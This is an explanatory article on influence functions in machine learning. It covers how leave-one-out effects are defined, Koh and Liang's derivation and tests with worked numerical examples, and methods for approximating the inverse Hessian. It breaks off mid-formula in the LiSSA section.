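# Influence functions: estimating what a model would be without one training example, and why one-step estimates do not describe a whole training run

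## What it means to remove a training example

An influence function estimates how a trained machine-learning model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. It comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s wanted to know how much a single observation could change a fitted line. Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), using it to estimate how a model's predictions would change if the model had been trained without a given example. They used these estimates to pick out wrongly labelled emails in a spam filter's training data, so that a person could check the most likely errors first.

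Researchers have since built many other methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, a field called training data attribution. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from that work that we should distinguish the quantity we want to know from the approximation we use to estimate it. We also need to define the quantity carefully, because "the model without this example" can mean several different models.

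### The parts of a training run

A model's parameters, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The training loss is the average of $L(z,\theta)$ over all $n$ training examples, and training is a search for parameters that make it small.

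The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and a small step against it lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be slow, so each step uses only a small batch of examples, a minibatch. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, write the plain form of the step as

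$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$, $|S_t|$ is the number of examples in it, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through the training data is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point along the way.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one entry for every pair of parameters. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-a)^2$ is a valley with its lowest point at $a$. Its slope is $h(\theta-a)$ and its second derivative is $h$, so a larger $h$ makes the valley narrower and steeper. Adding a constant slope of 1 tilts the curve and moves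 the lowest point to $a - 1/h$, a shift of 0.1 when $h$ is 10 and a shift of 10 when $h$ is 0.1. Removing an example from the training loss tilts the curve in much the same way, because it takes away that example's slope, and the curvature then determines how far the lowest point moves.

### The leave-one-out effect

Let $\theta$ be the parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after a second training run on the same data without example $z$. The query $q$ is the test example or output whose loss one wants to explain. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on $q$ is the difference between the two runs in the query's loss:

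$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta)$$

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, defines the influence of a training example $z$ so that a positive value means the model does worse on the query without $z$.

Suppose a toy model predicts the same number $\theta$ for everything, its loss on an example with value $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-z)^2$, and the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so full training gives $\theta = 4$ with the 10 and $\theta = 2$ without it. For a query with value 2, removing the 10 lowers the loss from 2 to 0, an effect of −2, so training on the 10 hurts the prediction. For a query with value 7, removing the 10 raises the loss from 4.5 to 12.5, an effect of +8, so training on it helps.

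### Choices the definition leaves open

Training normally starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. A second run without one example could reuse both or draw new ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish between asking how one specific model would have behaved with different training data and asking how a newly initialised and newly trained model would behave. For the specific model, every source of randomness has to match across the two runs. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, include among these sources the random state of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. If the randomness differs between the runs, the difference in their results combines the example's effect with chance, and separating the two requires averaging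 over many runs.

The order of the examples matters even in the toy model if training stops early. If training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and passes through the four values once, one at a time, each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the next value. The run ends at about 6.1 in the order 1, 2, 3, 10 and at 2.75 in the order 10, 1, 2, 3. Without the 10, both runs end at about 2.1, so removing it lowers $\theta$ by about 3.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

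Then there is the hole in the minibatch. Suppose the toy model trains on two minibatches, first (10, 1) and then (2, 3), with the same start and learning rate. The full run ends at 2.625. Without the 10, the result depends on what the programmer does with its place:

| Treatment of the empty place | Minibatches | Final $\theta$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty, still divide by 2 | (–, 1), (2, 3) | 1.375 | −1.25 |
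| Leave it empty, divide by the 1 example left | (1), (2, 3) | 1.5 | −1.125 |
| Move the later examples up | (1, 2), (3) | 1.875 | −0.75 |

Published definitions differ on what happens to the removed example's place in its minibatch. Hara and colleagues leave the place empty and still divide by the original batch size, so the other examples keep their original weight. Ilyas and Engstrom set the example's weight to zero, which has the same result. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, let the affected minibatch shrink from eight examples to seven and keep all later minibatches as they were. If the training code averages over whatever the minibatch holds, each of the seven counts for a seventh of the step instead of an eighth. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026), which removes a whole source, such as one artist's portfolio, from an image generator's training data, reruns training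 on the smaller dataset with the same random numbers, so the contents of the minibatches change too. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, put a different text in the vacant place, so they measure the effect of a substitution. In a minibatch of hundreds of examples, all these adjustments are tiny, but they can still matter because the effect being measured is tiny too.

An example can also appear more than once during training. Hara and colleagues remove it from every step that used it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, remove it from one chosen step and keep the rest of the sequence. The two definitions are equivalent in a single epoch but differ over several, because under the second the model still trains on the example at other steps.

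### Retraining from scratch and continued training

The second run, which leaves out the example, also needs a starting point. It can start from the original initial parameters (retraining from scratch, or a cold start) or from the finished parameters (continued training, or a warm start). Continued training takes much less compute, but the two methods can give opposite answers about the example's effect.

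Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples, with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$. Training on both from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0), we end at (1, 0), because nothing in the remaining data moves $b$. If we instead continue training from (1, 1), the parameters stay there, because the remaining loss is already zero. The second example therefore accounts for the whole value of $b$ under retraining but has no effect under continued training. The results differ because the remaining loss is flat in the direction of $b$, so every point with $a = 1$ is a minimum, and gradient descent settles on the one nearest to its starting point. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar picture to explain why the two procedures give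 different results in neural networks.

Continued training is also harder to interpret when the original training stopped before reaching a minimum, because the extra steps would have changed the model with or without the example. Bae and colleagues regard that part of the change as a nuisance. It matters when reading the published checks. Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a small image-recognition network by removing an example and training on from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps. The network had not converged after its original 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which reached a much less favourable verdict, also used continued training in its smallest experiment, with 7,500 further steps after an original 60,000. Both papers call this "retraining",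 which a reader could easily take to mean retraining from scratch.

### When the choices stop mattering

Koh and Liang formally define the removal of a training example by comparing two minimisers: the parameters with the lowest total loss over all the examples, and the parameters with the lowest total loss over all but one. The definition does not involve a training run. The comparison only makes sense if each loss has exactly one lowest point, so they assume that the training loss is strictly convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface passes above the surface between them. Such a surface cannot have two lowest points, because the line joining them would be level and the surface between them would dip below it, so neither point would be the lowest.

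Every run that reaches the minimum of a strictly convex loss therefore ends at the same parameters, whatever its initialisation or data order, and whether it retrains from scratch or continues training. The rule for dividing a minibatch doesn't affect the result either, because multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum. Schioppa and colleagues note that strict convexity guarantees one set of final parameters for each weight an example might have. The final parameters are then a function of that weight, and one can ask for the function's derivative. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, meets the condition if one adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The same penalty would also give the two-parameter model above a single minimum. However small the penalty is, it makes the loss curve upwards along the flat direction, so $b$ ends at 0 from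 either starting point.

The condition requires both a strictly convex loss and training that reaches the minimum. The toy model with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a strictly convex loss, but training order still mattered when training stopped after one pass.

A neural network's loss usually has no unique minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one. Basu and colleagues point out that different initialisations can lead to significantly different parameters with about the same loss. Bae and colleagues add that when a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings reach the lowest possible loss, and the details of the optimisation determine which one training finds. Large language models often go through their data only once, so each example contributes to a single step. Wang and colleagues argue that an example's place in the sequence then shapes its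 effect on the final model. A leave-one-out effect for a neural network is therefore not fully specified until one states the initialisation, the order of the examples, how the gap left by the removed example is handled, and where retraining starts.

### The cost of measuring it

Once those choices are settled, one could run the experiment, but this takes one extra training run per example. Hammoudeh and Lowd count $n+1$ runs for a training set of $n$ examples, though anyone who keeps all the resulting models can answer later queries without training again. Hara and colleagues call the computation demanding even for about 100 examples. Random variation increases the number of runs needed. Li and colleagues trained a small language model 2,550 times to cover 50 examples, because they repeated every comparison under 50 random seeds.

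Speck and Shepard measured the effect of single examples in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained copies of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Copies with the same seed were identical bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536, when their minibatches differed in one of 256 rows. Each run took 9.8 hours. The training data filled about 2.4 million rows, so doing a separate run for each row, one after another, would take about 2,700 years.

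Fifty steps after the change, copies that had trained on a given passage predicted it better than copies that had trained on another passage in the same place, by about 0.04 nats (a unit of loss), under all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For one of their two passages, this is good evidence that the effect faded, since the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats. For the other, it could detect only differences of at least 0.079 nats, which is larger than the early effect, so the effect may have persisted undetected. The final parameters were far from those of the unaltered twin, at 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The distance from the twin was nearly the same whether the inserted passage was fluent prose or random characters. Parameter distance is therefore a poor guide to what the model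 learned from the example, which is a good reason to define the leave-one-out effect by the loss on a query.

### Before 2017

Statisticians faced the same problem of repeated refitting on a smaller scale. In linear regression, a single outlier can shift the fitted line arbitrarily far, and the direct way to find it is to refit the line once for each observation left out. In 1972, Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife replaced deleting an observation with changing its weight by a vanishingly small amount. In 1974, Frank Hampel made the influence function a basic tool of robust statistics, the study of methods that hold up under bad data. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper measured how far regression coefficients move when one case is dropped, and he and Sanford Weisberg developed such "case deletion" diagnostics further in 1980 and 1982. Hara and colleagues recount that, for linear models, this work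 made it possible to calculate the effect of a deletion without refitting. The datasets were small. One in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper had 24 observations and 10 parameters, while the logistic regression on which Koh and Liang first checked their estimates had 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters.

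## The influence function and its derivation

Koh and Liang's formula uses the trained model's parameters to avoid a second training run. Like Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife, it calculates how fast the parameters that minimize the training loss move when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount. Removing the example reduces its weight to zero, so multiplying that rate by the change in weight gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

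### The derivation step by step

Let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$ be the training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. If training includes a penalty on the size of the parameters, Koh and Liang count the penalty as part of each example's loss. Now give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

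$\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is the original minimum when $\epsilon = 0$. When $\epsilon = -1/n$, the extra term cancels $z$'s share of the average and leaves the training loss without $z$. The remaining sum is divided by $n$ instead of $n-1$, but that does not change where its minimum is, so $\hat\theta_{-1/n}$ is exactly the leave-one-out model $\theta_{-z}$.

The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

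$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This equation determines the new minimum, but the unknown $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ sits inside both gradients and there is usually no way to solve for it directly. For small $\epsilon$, however, the new minimum lies close to the old one. We can then replace each gradient with its first-order expansion, which is its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change multiplied by the distance moved. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the move and $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian. The condition becomes

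$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon\left(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta\right) \approx 0$$

Two terms drop out. The gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta$ multiplies $\epsilon$ by a move that is itself proportional to $\epsilon$, so it shrinks much faster than the others. That leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for $\Delta$, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero gives the influence function for the parameters:

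$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

To get from the parameters to the query, we use the chain rule. The query's loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\left.\frac{dL(q,\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

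Finally, we treat this rate as constant all the way from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The two minus signs cancel, and the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is

$$L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

As before, a positive value marks a helpful example.

Other papers write the formula with a different sign or scale. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative with respect to added weight on an example, so a positive score marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the opposite sign, which corresponds to removing the example, and note the difference in a footnote in *Under the Influence*. Many papers also omit the factor $1/n$, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

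Koh and Liang describe their derivation as not fully rigorous. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives the rigorous version in an appendix, using the implicit function theorem. The gradient condition is a set of equations in the parameters and $\epsilon$, with one equation for each parameter. If the Hessian is invertible at $\hat\theta$, the theorem guarantees that for every $\epsilon$ close enough to zero the equations have exactly one solution near $\hat\theta$, and that this solution changes smoothly with $\epsilon$. Differentiating the condition at $\epsilon = 0$ then gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, the same answer as before. The theorem gives no bound on how close to zero $\epsilon$ must be, so it does not guarantee that the formula is accurate at $-1/n$.

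### What each factor does

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how strongly the example $z$ pulls on the parameters. At the minimum, the gradients of all $n$ examples sum to zero, so removing $z$ leaves gradients that sum to $-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. An example with a zero gradient has no predicted influence.

In logistic regression with two classes, each example's gradient includes a factor equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the model classifies an email correctly with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01, and if it classifies the email wrongly with 90% confidence, the factor is 0.9. Badly fitted examples, such as outliers and labelling errors, therefore tend to have the most influence.

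The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move when removing an example leaves the remaining gradients unbalanced. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. In a sharply curved direction, the loss on those examples rises quickly as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$, so a short move restores the balance. In a flat direction, the loss rises slowly and the parameters move much further. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, draws the same conclusion from an expression for the leave-one-out change in linear models.

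With more than one parameter, the inverse Hessian also changes the direction of the move. Suppose that a model has two parameters with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the example we remove has the gradient (1, 0). The example pulls only on the first parameter, yet the predicted move is $\frac{1}{n}(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. Raising the first parameter gives the training loss a slope in the second, and the second has to fall to cancel it. For a query with the gradient (1, 3), the predicted effect of removal is $\frac{1}{n}(\tfrac{2}{3} - 1) = -\frac{1}{3n}$, so the example appears harmful. If we leave out the inverse Hessian and just multiply the two gradients together, we get $+\frac{1}{n}$, and the example appears helpful.

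Koh and Liang found such reversals in real data. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of each training image on a test image of a 7. Because pixel values are never negative, leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training 7 count as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. Including the inverse Hessian shows that many of the training 7s are harmful, because the model treats them as so different from the test image that they lower its confidence that the test image is a 7.

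Only the part of the parameter change that lies along the query's gradient $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ contributes to the predicted effect on the query. If the parameters move at right angles to this gradient, the predicted effect is zero, however far they move.

### The premises and where they enter

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that the parameters are at its exact minimum.

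The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ drops out of the expansion because $\hat\theta$ is an exact minimum. If training stopped early, some gradient $g$ remains. In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider a Newton step from the stopping point, which approximates the loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature there and moves to the quadratic's minimum. To first order, the step is the sum of $-H^{-1}g$ and the usual influence term. Since $-H^{-1}g$ is the same whichever example one reweights, comparisons between examples can still hold when training is unfinished, if the parameters are already close to a minimum.

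The derivation requires the loss to be twice differentiable because it uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A loss with a kink has no second derivative at the kink, and the second derivative on either side can be misleading, as one of the 2017 tests showed.

Strict convexity makes $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ a function of $\epsilon$, for the reason given earlier. Koh and Liang also take it to mean that the Hessian is positive definite, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction and the Hessian has an inverse. This is a slightly stronger condition than strict convexity. The function $\theta^4$ is strictly convex, but its second derivative at the minimum is zero. Adding $\epsilon\theta$ moves the minimum to $-(\epsilon/4)^{1/3}$, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.000004 moves it by 0.01. The ratio of this movement to $\epsilon$ grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the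 minimum has no derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters rules this out, because it adds the same positive amount to the curvature everywhere.

The same derivation works at a strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian, even if the loss is not convex everywhere. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes the belief that the loss must be convex everywhere as a prevalent misconception. At such a minimum, the derivation predicts how that minimum will move, but not whether a new training run would end up there or in a different one. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually don't reach a strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian, because their losses often have flat or downward-curving directions. A later section covers what the formula measures in that case.

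None of these premises concerns the steps of training. Koh and Liang write that influence functions let us "differentiate through the training" (their quotation marks), but they differentiate the condition that holds once training has finished. The formula includes the final parameters and the training data, but not the initial parameters, the learning rate or the order of the examples. These omissions don't matter for a strictly convex loss trained to its minimum. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they do, in which a model trains on one dataset and then on another, and we want to know the effect of an example from the first. The formula cannot separate the two stages. If we compute it on the combined data, we assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the model may have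 partly forgotten the first while training on the second.

### A worked example: fitting a mean

The toy model that predicts the same number for everything is simple enough to check by hand. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the fit is $\hat\theta = 4$. Each example's gradient is $\theta - z$, so at the fit the four gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which add up to zero. Each second derivative is 1, so the Hessian is also 1.

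The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The formula underestimates the change because it keeps the old Hessian. The Hessian for all four examples is 4, so the formula divides the removed example's gradient of −6 by 4. Without the 10, the Hessian is 3, and dividing −6 by 3 gives the true change of −2. The error comes from the term $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\Delta$, which the derivation dropped. A Newton step on the remaining data includes this term, and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that such a step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

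For a query with value 3, the loss at the fit of 4 is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so the predicted change in loss is $1 \times (-1.5) = -1.5$. That would make the loss −1, which is impossible because a squared loss can't be negative. The true change is zero, because retraining moves the fit from one unit above the query to one unit below it. The formula predicts the right direction for the two queries from the previous section. It gives −3 for the query with value 2, where the true change is −2, and +4.5 for the query with value 7, where the true change is +8.

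The error of 1.5 for the query with value 3 arises because the formula puts the fit at 2.5 instead of 2 and treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is a parabola. The query's actual loss at 2.5 is 0.125, a change of −0.375 from the original 0.5, whereas the formula predicted −1.5. The straight line therefore accounts for 1.125 of the error, and the wrong parameter accounts for the other 0.375. This split depends on which error we correct first. If we correct the parameter but keep the straight line, the prediction becomes −2, which is further from the truth, so a better estimate of the parameters does not guarantee a better estimate of the loss.

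Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. Suppose there are $n$ examples, the removed example still lies 6 above the mean, and the query still lies 1 below it. The predicted move is $-6/n$ and the true move is $-6/(n-1)$, so the gap between them is $6/(n(n-1))$. The straight-line approximation omits half the square of the move, about $18/n^2$.

| $n$ | Predicted move | True move | Predicted loss change | True loss change |
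|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.15 | −0.1538 | −0.15 | −0.1420 |
| 400 | −0.015 | −0.01504 | −0.015 | −0.01492 |

When the number of training examples grows from 40 to 400, the effect of removing one becomes about ten times smaller and each error about a hundred times smaller, so the relative error falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

### More parameters, larger errors

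The mean has only one parameter. Cui notes that when the number of parameters stays fixed and the number of examples grows, the leave-one-out effect converges to the influence function, as in the table. When the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, the effect no longer converges to the influence function, and it depends in a complicated way on all the other examples.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyzed the influence function's error for logistic regression with $d$ random, normally distributed features, assuming that $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Their results imply that when one typical example is removed, the error in the estimated parameters is about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Removing the example changes the parameters by about $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the relative error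 is about $d/n$, which falls with more data and rises with more parameters.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimate with little extra computation by dividing each example's predicted move by $1 - h$. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. In the toy model, each example supplies a quarter of the curvature, so the corrected move is $-1.5/0.75 = -2$, which is the exact answer. Because all the examples in that model have the same leverage, the uncorrected formula still ranks them correctly by how far they move the fit. In real data, leverages differ, so the correction can change the ranking.

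Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on a logistic regression that distinguishes trucks from cars, with 9,600 training images and 2,048 features. They added one mislabelled image to the training set, then predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The original formula tended to underestimate the change, and the corrected one came much closer. People who use influence scores to look for bad data can therefore underestimate the effect of a mislabelled example.

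### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang first compared their estimates with retraining in a case that meets all the premises. They trained a penalized logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, computed the influence of every training image on its loss, and took the 500 with the largest scores, positive or negative. For each of the 500, they retrained the model without that one image. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the true ones, and Koh and Liang report the same pattern for other test images. In 2022 Bae and colleagues also found the formula accurate for penalized logistic regression on two small medical datasets.

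They used the formula itself to choose the 500 images, which make up less than 1% of the training set. The test could therefore catch an image with a large score and little real effect, but not one with a small score and a large effect. Choosing images this way can also inflate the correlation. When Basu and colleagues compared estimates with retraining in a small convolutional network, the correlation was good for the training examples with the highest scores and poor for those with the lowest.

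Koh and Liang also tested a harder case, a convolutional neural network (a type designed for images) with 2,616 parameters. They had to retrain it for every example they removed, so they kept it small and used only a tenth of the MNIST training images. The network was smooth, but its loss was not convex and training had not converged, so only one of the three premises held. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01 to its diagonal. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

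The "actual" changes came from continued training, not from retraining from scratch. A correlation also stays the same if every actual change is larger by the same amount or the same factor, so it would not reveal a drift that the extra steps caused for all 100 examples alike, or a formula that got every effect wrong by the same proportion. The result is good evidence that the formula can identify which of these examples mattered more to the trained network, but weaker evidence about how much they mattered.

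The remaining test relaxed the assumption that the loss is twice differentiable. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that typically uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is large when the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin. The loss slopes down to zero at $s = 1$ and is flat beyond it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at this kink, where it does not exist. Koh and Liang trained such a classifier on the 1s and 7s, set the derivatives at the kink to zero and applied the formula, which greatly overestimated the effects. The second derivatives don't show how close an example is to the kink, so the Hessian included only the curvature of the penalty on the parameters. But a small change in the parameters can move examples across the kink onto the sloping part of the loss, where they limit further change.

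They then replaced the hinge with a smooth curve, $t\log(1 + \exp((1-s)/t))$, which approaches the hinge as $t$ goes to zero. They used the curve only to calculate influence and did not change the trained classifier. With $t = 0.001$, the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining on the original hinge loss was 0.95 for the 100 most influential examples. With $t = 0.1$, it was 0.91. Influence functions can therefore work for a loss with kinks if a smooth loss approximates it closely.

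### Uses of the formula

Koh and Liang needed only a ranking to search for wrongly labelled emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails and scored each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking the emails in order of this score repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang used a logistic regression with 127 features and about 20,000 patients to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten. They removed 20 who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The new model misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, chosen at random, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential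 patient. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the feature that marks a patient as a child.

The derivation also covers changing an example instead of removing it. If a small weight moves from $z$ to an altered version $z'$, the parameters change at the rate $-H^{-1}(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta) - \nabla L(z,\hat\theta))$, which is the influence of $z'$ minus that of $z$. Koh and Liang used this to construct attacks on a classifier of dogs and fish, for which they trained only the top layer of a large image network. For each test image, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to see, retrained the top layer, and repeated both steps up to 100 times. This reversed the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. They observed these reversals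 in the retrained models rather than predicting them with the formula.

Koh and Liang claim this success only for small changes. In their discussion, they write that influence functions "measure the effect of local changes", meaning the response to an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, and that they depend on the model not changing too much. They leave open how to estimate the effect of a larger group of examples, such as all the patients from one hospital.

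## Approximating the inverse Hessian

Koh and Liang's formula avoids retraining but requires inverting the Hessian, which takes too much computation for most neural networks. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Even storing the matrix soon becomes impossible as $p$ grows, because it has $p^2$ entries. The Hessian of their 7,840-parameter logistic regression has about 61 million entries and fits on a laptop, but that of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 has about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$, which would fill about 60 petabytes at four bytes each.

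The formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with a gradient, and one can compute that product without writing out the Hessian or its inverse.

### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move along $v$, and two gradients are enough to estimate this:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla R(\hat\theta + \delta v) - \nabla R(\hat\theta - \delta v)}{2\delta}$$

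for a small $\delta$. An algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes the product without this approximation, at a similar cost. Both methods store only vectors of length $p$.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed these Hessian-vector products for language models with up to 100 billion parameters. One product for a 32-billion-parameter model took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs. Rounding limits the accuracy because a very small $\delta$ means subtracting two nearly equal gradients. Granziol and Juarev report typical errors of about $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in the 16-bit format common in training.

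### One solve per query

Because the Hessian is symmetric, one can apply its inverse once to the query's gradient instead of separately to each training example's gradient. Koh and Liang compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ and then take the dot product of $s$ with each training gradient.

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the query's gradient was (1, 3), which gives $s = (-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{5}{3})$. A training example with the gradient (1, 0) scores $-\tfrac{1}{3n}$, as before, and one with the gradient (0, 1) scores $\tfrac{5}{3n}$, without solving another linear system.

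This still leaves one gradient to compute per training example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that searching a language model's whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training, and that a naive implementation would repeat the search for every query. They compressed the solved vectors $s$ so that hundreds fit in memory and one pass over the data could serve them all. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) instead compresses the training gradients and stores them for later queries to reuse.

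### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

One can find $s$ without inverting $H$ by solving a minimisation problem. Let $v$ be the query's gradient. The function $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top Ht - v^\top t$ has gradient $Ht - v$, so when $H$ is positive definite, the function's minimum is at $t = H^{-1}v = s$. The conjugate gradient method minimises this function using one Hessian-vector product per step, and chooses each direction so that it does not undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it reaches the minimum in at most $p$ steps, and Koh and Liang found that far fewer usually give a good approximation.

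Stopping too soon can still change the conclusion. In the two-parameter example, the method starts at zero and reaches about (0.38, 1.15) after one step and the exact answer, $(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{5}{3})$, after two. Someone who stopped after one step would give the training example with gradient (1, 0) a positive score and call it helpful, but its exact score is negative, which means it is harmful.

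Each step of conjugate gradients goes through the whole training set, and the method copes badly with the noise of minibatches. Koh and Liang therefore also used LiSSA, the linear time stochastic second-order algorithm, which Agarwal and colleagues had developed for optimisation. It rests on the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which holds for matrices too if their curvature is not too large. The version now in general use starts with $u_0 = v$ and repeats

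$$u_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde H_j + \lambda I)\right)u_{j-1}$$

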